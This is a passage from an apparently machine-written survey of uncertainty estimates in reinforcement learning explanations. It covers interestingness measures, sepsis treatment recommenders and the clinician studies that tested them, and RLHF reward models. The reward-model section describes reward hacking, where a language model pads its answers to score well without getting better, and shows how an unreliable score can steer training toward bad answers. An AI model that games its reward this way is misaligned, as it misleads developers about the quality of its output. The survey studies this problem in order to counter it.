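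The confidence ratings could show whether people knew when they had misread the dashboard. But the questions in both studies were about the agent's decision-making. As in the Pacman study, someone could answer them perfectly by reading the agent's Q-values, even if those values were bad forecasts.

### Separate measures for unfamiliarity and chance

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, treat importance and the different kinds of uncertainty as separate quantities. Their toolkit, IxDRL, calculates up to seven "interestingness" measures at every time step and scales them to between −1 and 1. Four of them cover ideas that are easy to confuse:

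| Measure | What the toolkit compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probabilities of the agent's actions | The agent strongly favours one action |
| Riskiness | The best and worst Q-values | A wrong action could be costly |
| Stochasticity | Possible returns from the same action | The outcome depends on chance |
| Familiarity | Predictions from an ensemble | The models agree about what happens next |

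Riskiness is closest to XRL-DINE's measure of importance. For agents without Q-values, the toolkit uses the gap between the two most probable actions instead. The other three measures track the expected return, how quickly it is changing and whether rewards differ from what the agent expected.

Familiarity is the measure of epistemic uncertainty. It comes from K models that each predict the next state:

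F = 1 − (2 / K²) Σ d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the predictions of models i and j, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. With five models, familiarity is 0.84 if every pair of predictions is 0.1 apart and 0.2 if every pair is 0.5 apart. The formula compares predicted states, so high familiarity doesn't mean the Q-values are right. Five models could agree on where the delivery robot will be next even if the robot's estimate of the near-collision penalty is badly wrong.

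The toolkit can calculate familiarity only if the agent has such an ensemble. Of the three agents in the paper, only the Hopper agent, which controlled a simulated one-legged robot, had one. The Breakout agent predicted a distribution of returns, so the toolkit could measure stochasticity but not familiarity. The toolkit could measure neither for the third agent, which commanded units in the strategy game StarCraft II.

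The Hopper agent shows why confidence and familiarity need separate names. It performed well and consistently, and its familiarity was close to 1, but its average confidence was only −0.8. For the foot joint, confidence rose as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. Someone who read low confidence as a lack of experience could order more training when confidence is low only because several actions are about equally good.

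These familiarity values came from 1,000 runs in the environment the agent had trained in, so high values were expected. A better test would change the robot's weight or the floor's friction, then check whether familiarity dropped before the robot fell.

The stochasticity score is harder to interpret. For each action, the toolkit calculates an index D of how widely the possible returns are spread, then averages 1 − 4|D − 0.5| over the actions. D is 0 when a single return is certain, and 1 when the lowest and highest returns on the scale are equally likely and no other return is possible. The published formula gives −1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a certain return from an even chance of the best or worst one. The score is highest when D is 0.5, which is roughly the value for returns spread evenly over the whole scale.

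A high stochasticity score may not reflect real chance either. Sequeira and Gervasio grouped the Breakout runs by their interestingness scores. The group with the highest average stochasticity contained 70 runs, all of which scored exactly 359 points in 740 steps. The agent had sent the ball above the wall, where it bounced around and destroyed bricks without further help. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent received different rewards in situations that looked the same to it. If so, the measure reflected details the agent couldn't distinguish.

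The 2023 paper has no user study. In an earlier study, Sequeira and Gervasio showed people short video clips of moments selected by such measures. Clips chosen by some measures conveyed an agent's abilities better than others, and seeing a variety of moments helped people understand what it could and couldn't do. That supports using these measures to choose examples, but the participants weren't reading uncertainty scores.

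### Showing how well an agent generalises

Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an interface for an agent with a known weakness. The agent played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points by moving along lines while avoiding enemies. Although it seemed to use clever tactics, such as hiding until enemies had passed, it scored worse on average when the researchers removed a single enemy, which should have made the game easier. It had apparently learned to use the enemies' positions as cues for its own moves.

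The interface plots two quantities as the game goes on. Value estimate error adds up the differences between the agent's predicted returns and the returns it actually gets, from the current step to the end of the game. The other quantity is the distance to the nearest training example:

distance = the smallest ‖F(s) − F(s*)‖² over all stored training states s*

F(s) is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer for state s. A small prediction error suggests that the agent can generalise if the state is far from any training example, but if the state is close to one, the agent may only have memorised a familiar situation. The interface also explains the graph in words.

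The distance depends on which differences the network represents, and those may not be the ones that matter. If removing an enemy barely changes the numbers in that layer, the altered game will look familiar even though the agent plays it badly.

Value estimate error compares predictions with real outcomes, but it mixes model error with chance. The robot's correct Q-value for the square is 5.1. On any single trip, this differs from the actual return by 2 points if no pedestrian steps out and by 18 if one does, for an average error of 3.6. A robot that had never learned about pedestrians would predict 7.1. It would be right on nine trips in ten and wrong by 20 points on the tenth, for an average error of only 2, so it would appear to understand the square better. The problem is smaller in a game with little randomness. Druce and colleagues also note that the interface can't calculate this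 error live, because the game must finish first.

A third part of the interface tests generalisation directly by showing what would happen if the game added a line, filled one in or moved the player. A green border means the agent would still get more than 75 per cent of its usual average score, and a red border means less. This check doesn't depend on the agent's Q-values or its network's measure of similarity, but it only covers the changes that the designers thought to try.

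### Higher trust and better-placed trust

Druce and colleagues tested the interface with 18 people. One group saw the explanations and the other saw only the game. Participants watched three agents in 12 video sequences each, then rated their trust in the system and their acceptance of it from 1 to 5. Finally, they looked at 36 frozen game states and predicted how well each agent would do.

| | With explanations | Without | Result |
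|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | t(10) = 1.71, p = 0.058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | t(10) = 2.72, p = 0.03 |
| Predicting performance | Slightly better | Slightly worse | Inconclusive |

The increase in trust was not statistically significant, as the results section correctly states, although the abstract says it was. The p-value of 0.058 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12.

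The difference in acceptance was significant, but the questions favoured the group with explanations. The questions were about whether the interface would help someone understand how the agent performs in different conditions. The other group's interface was little more than a video of the game, so that group seems to have had little reason to agree. The group with explanations also had about 15 minutes of training on the interface, while the other group had less than five.

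Even a clear increase in average trust would not have shown that the explanations worked. These agents were unreliable outside familiar conditions, so a good explanation should have lowered people's trust in some situations, and an average can't show whether people trusted the agent in the right ones. If an agent played well in half of the situations and badly in the other half, an average trust rating of 3.3 could mean that people gave it 4.2 when it played well and 2.4 when it played badly, or the other way round.

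One trust question asked participants whether they could judge when to trust the agent, but people can believe they have this ability when they don't. The prediction task came closest to testing it. If the explanations had taught participants where the agents failed, their predictions should have improved, but the study found no clear improvement.

### Marking decisions by importance and uncertainty

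Some recent work still selects situations by importance alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains the decisions of an agent that moves bicycles between five docking stations. It does this by showing similar situations in which the agent would have acted differently. The researchers tested their software on 100 of the 306 states the agent encountered, choosing those with a large difference between the best and worst actions. This is a sensible way to find high-stakes decisions, but it doesn't look for those where the agent's estimates are least reliable.

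*Explain to Gain* (Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) instead uses explanation measures in training to improve the agent's performance. The kind of uncertainty a measure captures matters here too, because more practice can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

XRL-DINE shows Q-values without intervals, and IxDRL reports familiarity separately from the values it might cast doubt on. A dashboard could bring the two together with ensemble intervals on the differences between actions, as suggested earlier for the RDX. Here are three invented decisions, with the advantage of the first action over the second in each of five networks:

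| Decision | Advantage in each network | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a flooded road | 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Avoid a new building site | 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Cross a park at night | −3, −1, 0, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

A filter based on average Q-values would mark the flooded road and the building site as equally important. Intervals would show that the networks' estimates of how much the robot gains by avoiding each place are close together for the road but not for the building site.

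The same filter would skip the park because the average advantage is only 0.2. Two networks predict that crossing it is worth 2 or 3 points more than the alternative, but another predicts a loss of 3, so the predictions nearly cancel out in the average. To catch such cases, the dashboard would need to apply its filter to each network before averaging, or mark strong disagreement separately.

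## Treatment recommendations for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Both treatments can do harm, and guidelines leave much of the dosing to doctors' judgement. Several research groups have trained reinforcement learning systems to recommend doses. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) proposed that such a system should show doctors two separate measures of uncertainty, one due to limited data on similar patients and one due to the unpredictability of the illness.

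### A patient as one of 750 states

The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It divides a stay in intensive care into four-hour steps. At each step it uses vital signs, laboratory results and other data to assign the patient to one of 750 states, each a group of similar patients. Its 25 actions combine five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. Rewards depend on whether the patient survives, and returns range from −100 to 100.

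The system learns from hospital records and never tries a treatment itself, so developers can't observe how patients would do under its policy. They instead average the outcomes of past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors acted as the policy would have. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues trained their own version on data from 18,143 patients and estimated its value at 83.8. If few doctors acted as the policy recommends, such an estimate depends on few patients.

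Festor and colleagues adapted this patient model using records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays in Boston. Their model has 752 states, presumably the 750 groups plus two end states for survival and death. With 25 possible actions in each state, the agent has to estimate returns for 18,800 combinations, many of which are rare or absent in the records.

### Two variances from one network

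The agent predicts a distribution of returns, using a method that Clements and colleagues developed in 2019. It represents the distribution by N quantiles, which are values that a given share of outcomes falls below. It also learns a probability distribution over its own network parameters θ. Drawing several sets of parameters gives several versions of the network, much like an ensemble. If y_i(θ) is the i-th quantile predicted with parameters θ, then

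epistemic variance = average over i of [variance over θ of y_i(θ)]

aleatoric variance = variance over i of [average over θ of y_i(θ)]

The first formula measures how much the versions disagree about each quantile. The second averages the versions first, then measures how far apart the quantiles are. Here is an invented comparison of two treatments for one patient, with three versions of the network and only two quantiles, a poor outcome and a good one:

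| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Q-value | Epistemic standard deviation | Aleatoric standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 8 and 92 | 10 and 90 | 12 and 88 | 50 | 1.6 | 40 |
| Vasopressor | 14 and 34 | 44 and 64 | 74 and 94 | 54 | 24.5 | 10 |

All three versions predict that fluids could turn out very well or very badly. For the vasopressor, each version predicts a narrow range of outcomes, but the range is higher in some versions than in others.

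The two variances add up to the total variance of all the predictions, but other methods divide that total differently. Suppose one version predicts outcomes of 0 and 100, and another predicts 50 and 50. The formulas above give an epistemic and an aleatoric variance of 625 each. The method that Charpentier and colleagues describe, which averages the spreads and takes the variance of the means, gives an epistemic variance of 0 and an aleatoric variance of 1,250. A doctor would want to know that the versions agree on the Q-value but disagree on whether the outcome varies.

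### Tests on grids and on patient records

Festor and colleagues first tried the method on two small grids. In the first, moves were not random, but the agent kept its experiences of leaving the central square only 1 per cent of the time. The method correctly gave that square high epistemic uncertainty. In the second, the agent walked past a cliff, and at each step wind had a 20 per cent chance of pushing it downwards. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher where the wind had more chances to blow the agent off, and fell as the agent neared the goal. Epistemic uncertainty was higher in the far squares, which the agent seldom reached because it usually fell first.

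On the sepsis data, epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in frequently visited states and high only in less visited ones. According to the paper's text, the visit counts came from the hospital records, but the plot's caption says they came from simulating the learned policy. The difference matters because a state could be common under the policy but rare in the records.

The result also applies to states rather than to individual treatments. A state may contain thousands of patients, only three of whom received the recommended dose. Doctors deciding whether to follow the recommendation need to know the uncertainty for that dose. The agent estimates it, but the plot does not show whether that estimate is accurate.

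Festor and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They acknowledge that real patients change continuously and in more complex ways than in their patient model, and that extending the estimates to these more realistic settings remains a challenge.

### How a penalty could change the treatment

They argue for agents that take risk into account, but report no experiment in which the agent penalises uncertainty. The two invented treatments show what a penalty could do. Suppose the agent subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation from each Q-value:

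| Uncertainty penalised | Fluids | Vasopressor | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 54 | Vasopressor |
| Epistemic | 49.6 | 47.9 | Fluids |
| Aleatoric | 40 | 51.5 | Vasopressor |
| Both, as one total | 40 | 47.4 | Vasopressor |

Only the epistemic penalty changes the recommendation. If that penalty is less than about 0.17 standard deviations, the agent would still recommend the vasopressor. An agent that combined the two kinds of uncertainty would also keep recommending the vasopressor, despite its greater epistemic uncertainty, because outcomes vary more with the fluids.

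An epistemic penalty also favours treatments that doctors already use often, since those have the most data. This makes sense for a system that cannot experiment on patients, but it would make the system less likely to find a better treatment that few doctors have tried.

### Doubting the advice or watching the patient

If the records contain few similar patients who received the recommended dose, the recommendation is doubtful. Festor and colleagues say that clinicians should then give it little weight. Clinicians could rely on their own assessment or ask a colleague. If the records contain many such patients whose outcomes varied widely, the recommendation may be the best available, but the patient could still deteriorate. Clinicians should then watch the patient closely and reassess the treatment sooner.

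The paper sketches a display that would support both responses. It uses epistemic uncertainty to give a confidence score for the recommendation and aleatoric uncertainty to forecast how variable the patient's outcome is. Festor and colleagues did not test the sketch on clinicians.

They also suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the most uncertain patients and leave the others to the AI. This would be dangerous if clinicians took low aleatoric uncertainty to mean that a patient is doing well. With returns of 100 for survival and −100 for death, the standard deviation is 44 for both a patient with a 5 per cent risk of dying and one with a 95 per cent risk. It is 100 for a patient with a 50 per cent risk.

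Low epistemic uncertainty can mislead as well. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the records only partly capture. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state, but half look much sicker at the bedside in ways nobody recorded. A drug raises survival from 40 to 50 per cent in the sicker half and from 80 to 90 per cent in the rest. If doctors give it to 400 of the sicker patients and 100 of the others, 58 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 72 per cent of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful even though it improves survival in both groups. With ten times as many records, the error would remain but the estimated epistemic uncertainty would fall, so the display would show more confidence in the wrong advice.

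### Prescriptions with and without explanations

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested how the AI Clinician's advice affects doctors. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe both drugs for 16 patient cases, the first four for practice. In the other 12, doctors saw the patient's data alone or with one of three additions. The table shows how much each addition changed the average dose prescribed for the same patients.

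| Addition | Fluid, ml per hour | Vasopressor, mcg per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Doses other doctors had given | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

These shifts measure only how much doses changed, not whether they moved towards the recommendation. The explanation made little difference to the size of the shifts. Doctors rated its usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Some said the features it listed made no physiological sense.

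Neither AI condition showed uncertainty, which Nagendran and colleagues list as a limitation. The explanation could even have hidden a reason for doubt, because it listed only the five features, out of more than 40, on which the patient was closest to the average of their group. A patient who was unusual in every other respect would still have had five close matches. The spread in the display of other doctors' doses showed how much doctors differ in their prescribing, not how reliable the recommendation was.

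### Following part of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues studied 24 clinicians as they thought aloud about four patients, chosen because the AI's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done. Every clinician worked through four displays in the same order: no AI, a recommendation in words, a chart of the features that determined the patient's state, and a bar chart ranking five treatments by Q-value.

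Clinicians chose the recommended combination of changes to fluids and vasopressors in about 42 per cent of decisions with AI and 33 per cent without it. With only 24 decisions per display, this difference has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a 7-point scale when they saw the feature chart than when they saw words alone (p = 0.018). They also rated cases with the bar chart 1.08 points harder than those without AI (p = 0.003), although practice or fatigue could have affected these ratings because the order was fixed.

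The clinicians' comments were more informative than the agreement rates. Seven clinicians ignored the advice, three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always accepted some of it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by following the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, or by giving fluids first and waiting to see whether they worked.

Clinicians rejected the system's advice for several reasons. Eleven wanted bedside information that the system lacked, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs. Some found the recommended fluid doses absurdly small. Others objected to committing to a risky treatment for four hours, or to giving vasopressors before fluids, which goes against the guidelines. Several also wanted evidence, preferably from a randomised trial, that the system improved patients' outcomes.

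The bar chart showed Q-values without intervals or any other estimate of uncertainty. Its colours showed how often doctors had chosen each treatment for similar patients, which gave some indication of how much data each Q-value was based on. One clinician who had planned to restart vasopressors switched to fluids partly because few doctors had made the same choice.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

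In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians treated a mannequin in a simulated ward. Each prescribed doses for six patients before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, four safe ones and two unsafe ones that gave extreme doses of one or both drugs. They told the physicians that the system had performed well on past records but had not been tested in live use.

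Physicians changed their prescriptions in 46 per cent of trials. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract's figure of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations also includes physicians who asked for a second opinion, while the 29 per cent does not. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 57 per cent of trials with unsafe advice and 36 per cent of those with safe advice (p = 0.0051). When a researcher playing the nurse argued for the unsafe dose, two junior physicians agreed to let it go ahead.

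Every recommendation came with four explanations. One described in words how much higher the recommended treatment's Q-value was than those of the alternatives. None of the explanations gave an uncertainty estimate. All the physicians had the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of these physicians. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Individual explanations drew about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. Physicians seem to have recognised extreme doses mainly from their medical knowledge. An epistemic warning would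 be most useful when the AI recommends a plausible dose based on data from only a few patients, because physicians would find that harder to spot.

### Showing how many patients received a treatment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown clinicians separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty from a reinforcement learning system for sepsis. The closest, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), used a system that finds similar patients without reinforcement learning. In it, 25 physicians training in intensive care made decisions about four complex cases, three of them with AI. Some displays showed how many of 100 similar patients had received a treatment and what happened to them. If fewer than 10 had received it, the display gave no recommendation.

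That cut-off is a simple response to epistemic uncertainty, but estimates just above it are still imprecise. If 3 of 10 patients died, the standard error of the death rate is about 14 percentage points. Some participants were frustrated that estimates were often missing for the treatments they were considering. Others took a low count as a sign that their peers had judged against a treatment. One physician planned to stop fluids and give a drug that removes excess fluid, but changed the plan on seeing that almost nobody had done this. A low count can mean that other doctors rejected a treatment or that the records contain little information about it, and the display did not distinguish between the two.

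The displays also marked statistically significant differences in risk between treatments. When one patient's vasopressor options showed no significant difference in mortality, a participant concluded that the choice "wouldn't have changed much". That does not follow when the groups are small. If 20 of the 100 similar patients received a treatment and mortality was around 25 per cent, a true difference of 15 percentage points would usually not be significant.

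Forecasts near 50 per cent had a more useful effect. One physician read that a patient was as likely as not to need vasopressors and decided to give a small amount of fluid and watch the response. This kind of monitoring is appropriate when uncertainty is aleatoric, although one physician's comment is only an illustration.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 228 US critical care physicians received one of three types of AI advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, although following every recommendation would have led to the optimal treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for physicians who saw a less prescriptive type of advice. The types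 differed in how much of the reasoning they left to the physician, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty.

The researchers think that even weak advice helped by prompting physicians to reconsider their own assessments. A warning that the system's data include few similar patients might encourage this, or it might lead physicians to dismiss the advice without further thought. An experiment would have to score physicians' final treatment choices, because counting how often they reject doubtful advice would not distinguish these two responses.

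## Reward models that score language model answers

The sepsis systems could take their reward from hospital records of whether each patient survived. No comparable record shows whether a chatbot's answer was good, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. The language model, the neural network that writes the answers, then produces new ones for the reward model to score. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Developers can also skip training the language model this way and use best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one.

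### What a single score hides

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) imagine a reward model that bases 40 per cent of an answer's score on helpfulness and 60 per cent on length. A language model trained on it would learn to pad its answers, and the total score would not show why. Such padding is an example of reward hacking, in which a language model finds ways to score well without getting better.

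A single score doesn't show how reliable it is. Many recent systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each score is above or below the group's mean. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, illustrate how an unreliable score can distort this training, using four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8.0. A long, repetitive one full of buzzwords is mistakenly scored 20.0, which raises the group's mean to 9.0. The good answer is then 0.15 standard deviations below the mean and the bad one 1.66 above it, so training discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the bad one.

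### Scores for separate attributes

Wang and colleagues' reward model, ArmoRM, gives each answer 19 scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns them from ratings, which contain more information than comparisons. If two answers have ratings of 1 and 5, a comparison records the same result as for ratings of 2 and 3. A small network then reads the prompt and assigns each attribute a weight:

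R = Σ w_i r_i

The weights w_i are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and a small one for a maths problem. Because both answers to a prompt use the same weights, the difference between their totals splits into one part for each attribute, w_i × [r_i(A) − r_i(B)]. This breakdown resembles an RDX, except that it compares rewards for finished answers instead of Q-values.

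Wang and colleagues found that most attribute scores rose with verbosity. They corrected each score by subtracting just enough of the verbosity score to bring its correlation with verbosity to zero across a reference dataset. Because the correlation is zero only on average, a corrected score could still favour long answers to some kinds of prompt and short answers to others.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it started from. A reward model about 40 times as large scored 89.3. Splitting the score therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether people could use the attributes to find a fault.

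Good attribute ratings are scarce, because people can compare two answers more easily than they can rate each one on several scales. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined a single-score model with a separate attribute model. On unfamiliar prompts, the pair did worse in best-of-n sampling than a single-score model alone, because the attribute model was too weak. They then trained one network with two outputs, an overall score learned from comparisons and a set of attribute scores learned from ratings. Training on each task improved performance on the other, and a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion.

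The overall score by itself worked about as well as its average with the attribute scores. A developer who uses only the overall score, however, can't treat the attributes as its reasons, because the network doesn't add them up to get it. Zhang and colleagues prove a looser connection, under certain assumptions:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

If, for illustration, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, an overall score of 4 guarantees an average of 1.8. An answer that scores 3.6 for coherence and 0 for correctness would meet that guarantee.

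Preset attributes can also miss the real reason for a score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations from differences between high- and low-scoring answers, then adds or removes the feature each explanation names to see whether the score changes. *BiasReducer* (2026) finds where a reward model represents length, confidence or sycophancy and reduces their influence without retraining the model. Such methods can show that a score depends on length, but not how much the score would change if the reward model were trained on different comparisons.

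### Upper and lower bounds on a reward

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate that uncertainty. Each method predicts a reward r and an uncertainty u for every answer, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The designer chooses β.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks that read the output of the same fixed language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments to the language model's own layers |
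| Dropout | 20 predictions, each with a different random part of the network switched off |
| Bayesian linear head | A probability distribution over the weights of a single final layer |

The first three methods measure uncertainty as the standard deviation of their predictions. The Bayesian head calculates its uncertainty as u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. The matrix H measures how much the training comparisons varied in each direction, so u is large when an answer differs from the others in a way those comparisons rarely covered. The 20 heads can share errors, as members of other ensembles do, because they all depend on one language model's output.

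Suppose the reward for answer A is between 1.0 and 2.0, and the reward for answer B is between 0.5 and 1.5. The probability that people prefer A is then at most

1 / (1 + exp(−[2.0 − 0.5])) = 0.82

and at least

1 / (1 + exp(−[1.0 − 1.5])) = 0.38

The midpoints, 1.5 and 1.0, give 0.62. A reader who saw only 0.62 would expect people to prefer A, although the intervals also allow for the possibility that they prefer B.

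These bounds may be too wide, because errors shared by the two scores cancel when one is subtracted from the other, as they do for reward bars. If every model in an ensemble scored A 0.5 above B, all of them would give a probability of 0.62, however wide the separate intervals for A and B were.

### Accuracy and calibration in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. A good method should be confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong. The ranking score rewards this:

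ranking score = (confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

Here are three invented reward models, each right on 80 of 100 comparisons:

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 50 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Always confident | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Never confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To measure calibration, *RewardUQ* groups predictions of similar probability and compares each group's average prediction with the observed share of choices. An upper or lower bound counts as wrong only if the observed share lies beyond it. An interval from 0 to 100 per cent would therefore count as perfectly calibrated even though it is useless, so the ranking score is also needed.

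The researchers trained on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of heads on one training dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained to predict human preferences. Increasing model size helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

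In the two models examined most closely, calibration error was below 0.1 for the predictions and below 0.01 for the bounds. *RewardUQ* didn't use the estimates to train a language model, so a high ranking score doesn't guarantee better answers.

### Prediction intervals that cover most answers

Pan and colleagues start from a target, such as intervals that contain the true rating 90 per cent of the time. Their reward model predicts quantiles of the rating, which divide the scale into slots that should be equally likely to contain it. For each held-out answer with a known rating, they then count how many neighbouring slots are needed to include that rating, always using the narrowest run of that many slots.

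With 99 held-out answers and a target of 90 per cent, the method takes the 90th smallest count. If that count is 9, the interval for every new answer is its narrowest run of 9 slots. The new answer's count is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 counts, so the interval contains the true rating at least 90 per cent of the time. This technique, conformal prediction, works even if the predicted quantiles are poor, as long as the new answers come from the same source as the held-out ones.

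The guarantee holds on average across answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are to everyday questions and 200 are mathematical proofs. If the intervals contain the true rating for 98 per cent of the everyday answers and 58 per cent of the proofs, overall coverage is 90 per cent, even though the intervals are wrong for 42 per cent of the proofs.

Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target for almost every individual answer too, but only as the data grow without limit. The proof also assumes that the learned quantiles become accurate and that each answer's possible ratings have a single peak. Ratings of contested answers may not have a single peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that raters often form clusters or opposing camps. If half of them rate an answer 1 and the other half rate it 5, the median could be 3, a rating nobody gave.

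Training a language model weakens even the average guarantee, because the model learns to write answers unlike those used for calibration. The interval may not widen for these answers. The quantiles describe how ratings varied among similar training answers, so a reward model can predict a narrow range for an answer unlike any it was trained on.

To limit the damage from doubtful scores, Pan and colleagues shrink each answer's influence on training by

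signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where the signal is the real variation in quality within the group. They calculate the noise variance as (interval width / 1.645)². For a normal distribution, a 90 per cent interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so this makes the noise variance four times too large. With a signal variance of 4 and a true noise variance of 1, the answer should keep 80 per cent of its influence but keeps only 50.

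The experiments measured errors on the half of the answers with the narrowest intervals. On the HelpSteer dataset, the mean squared error was 0.387, compared with 0.396 for the best competing method and 0.611 for a random half scored by an ordinary reward model. Interval width therefore helped identify accurate scores. The results do not show how often the 90 per cent intervals contained the true rating. The abstract claims less reward hacking and better answers, but all the reported results are offline, and the paper leaves broader tests in training to future work.

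### Uncertainty for each attribute

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, combined the two remedies. Their reward model, URM, predicts a mean and a variance for each attribute. It then combines the means using weights that are either fixed or chosen by a network, as in ArmoRM. For the uncertainty of the whole answer, however, it adds the variances without weights. If the attributes' errors are independent, the variance of the total is Σ w_i² σ_i², which can be very different:

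| | Weight | Variance of the score | Contribution to the variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.0144 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| Verbosity | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.13 | 0.0325 |

In this invented case, URM's uncertainty would be 1.13, with 88 per cent of it from verbosity. A filter might discard the answer as too uncertain, although the standard deviation of its total score is only 0.18.

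Lou and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption because separate scores disentangle the attributes. Most of ArmoRM's scores rose with verbosity, which makes shared errors more likely but doesn't disprove the assumption, since attributes can rise together without sharing errors.

URM's variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, the natural variation in people's preferences. An ensemble of three URMs adds the largest gap between their rewards as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Both measures rose when Lou and colleagues used numerical calculations to imitate unfamiliar data. People should rarely disagree about whether a calculation is right, so the higher variance within a single URM seems to reflect missing knowledge rather than varied preferences.

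The version of URM with more informative variances was slightly less accurate, scoring 91.7 on RewardBench compared with 92.9 for another version. Without an uncertainty penalty, a language model trained on URM's rewards beat its original version in 60.2 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Using the variances to penalise highly uncertain answers during training raised that figure, although a very strict threshold left too few answers to learn from.

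### When the weights are uncertain too

Neither URM nor ArmoRM gives any uncertainty for the weights. Suppose an overall score is a weighted average of two attributes, correctness and clarity. The weight on correctness is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining weight is on clarity. For each attribute, the difference between two answers' scores has a standard error of 0.2, and the errors are independent.

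| A's advantage in correctness | A's advantage in clarity | Total | Standard deviation with exact weights | Standard deviation with uncertain weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| +1.5 | −0.9 | +0.3 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

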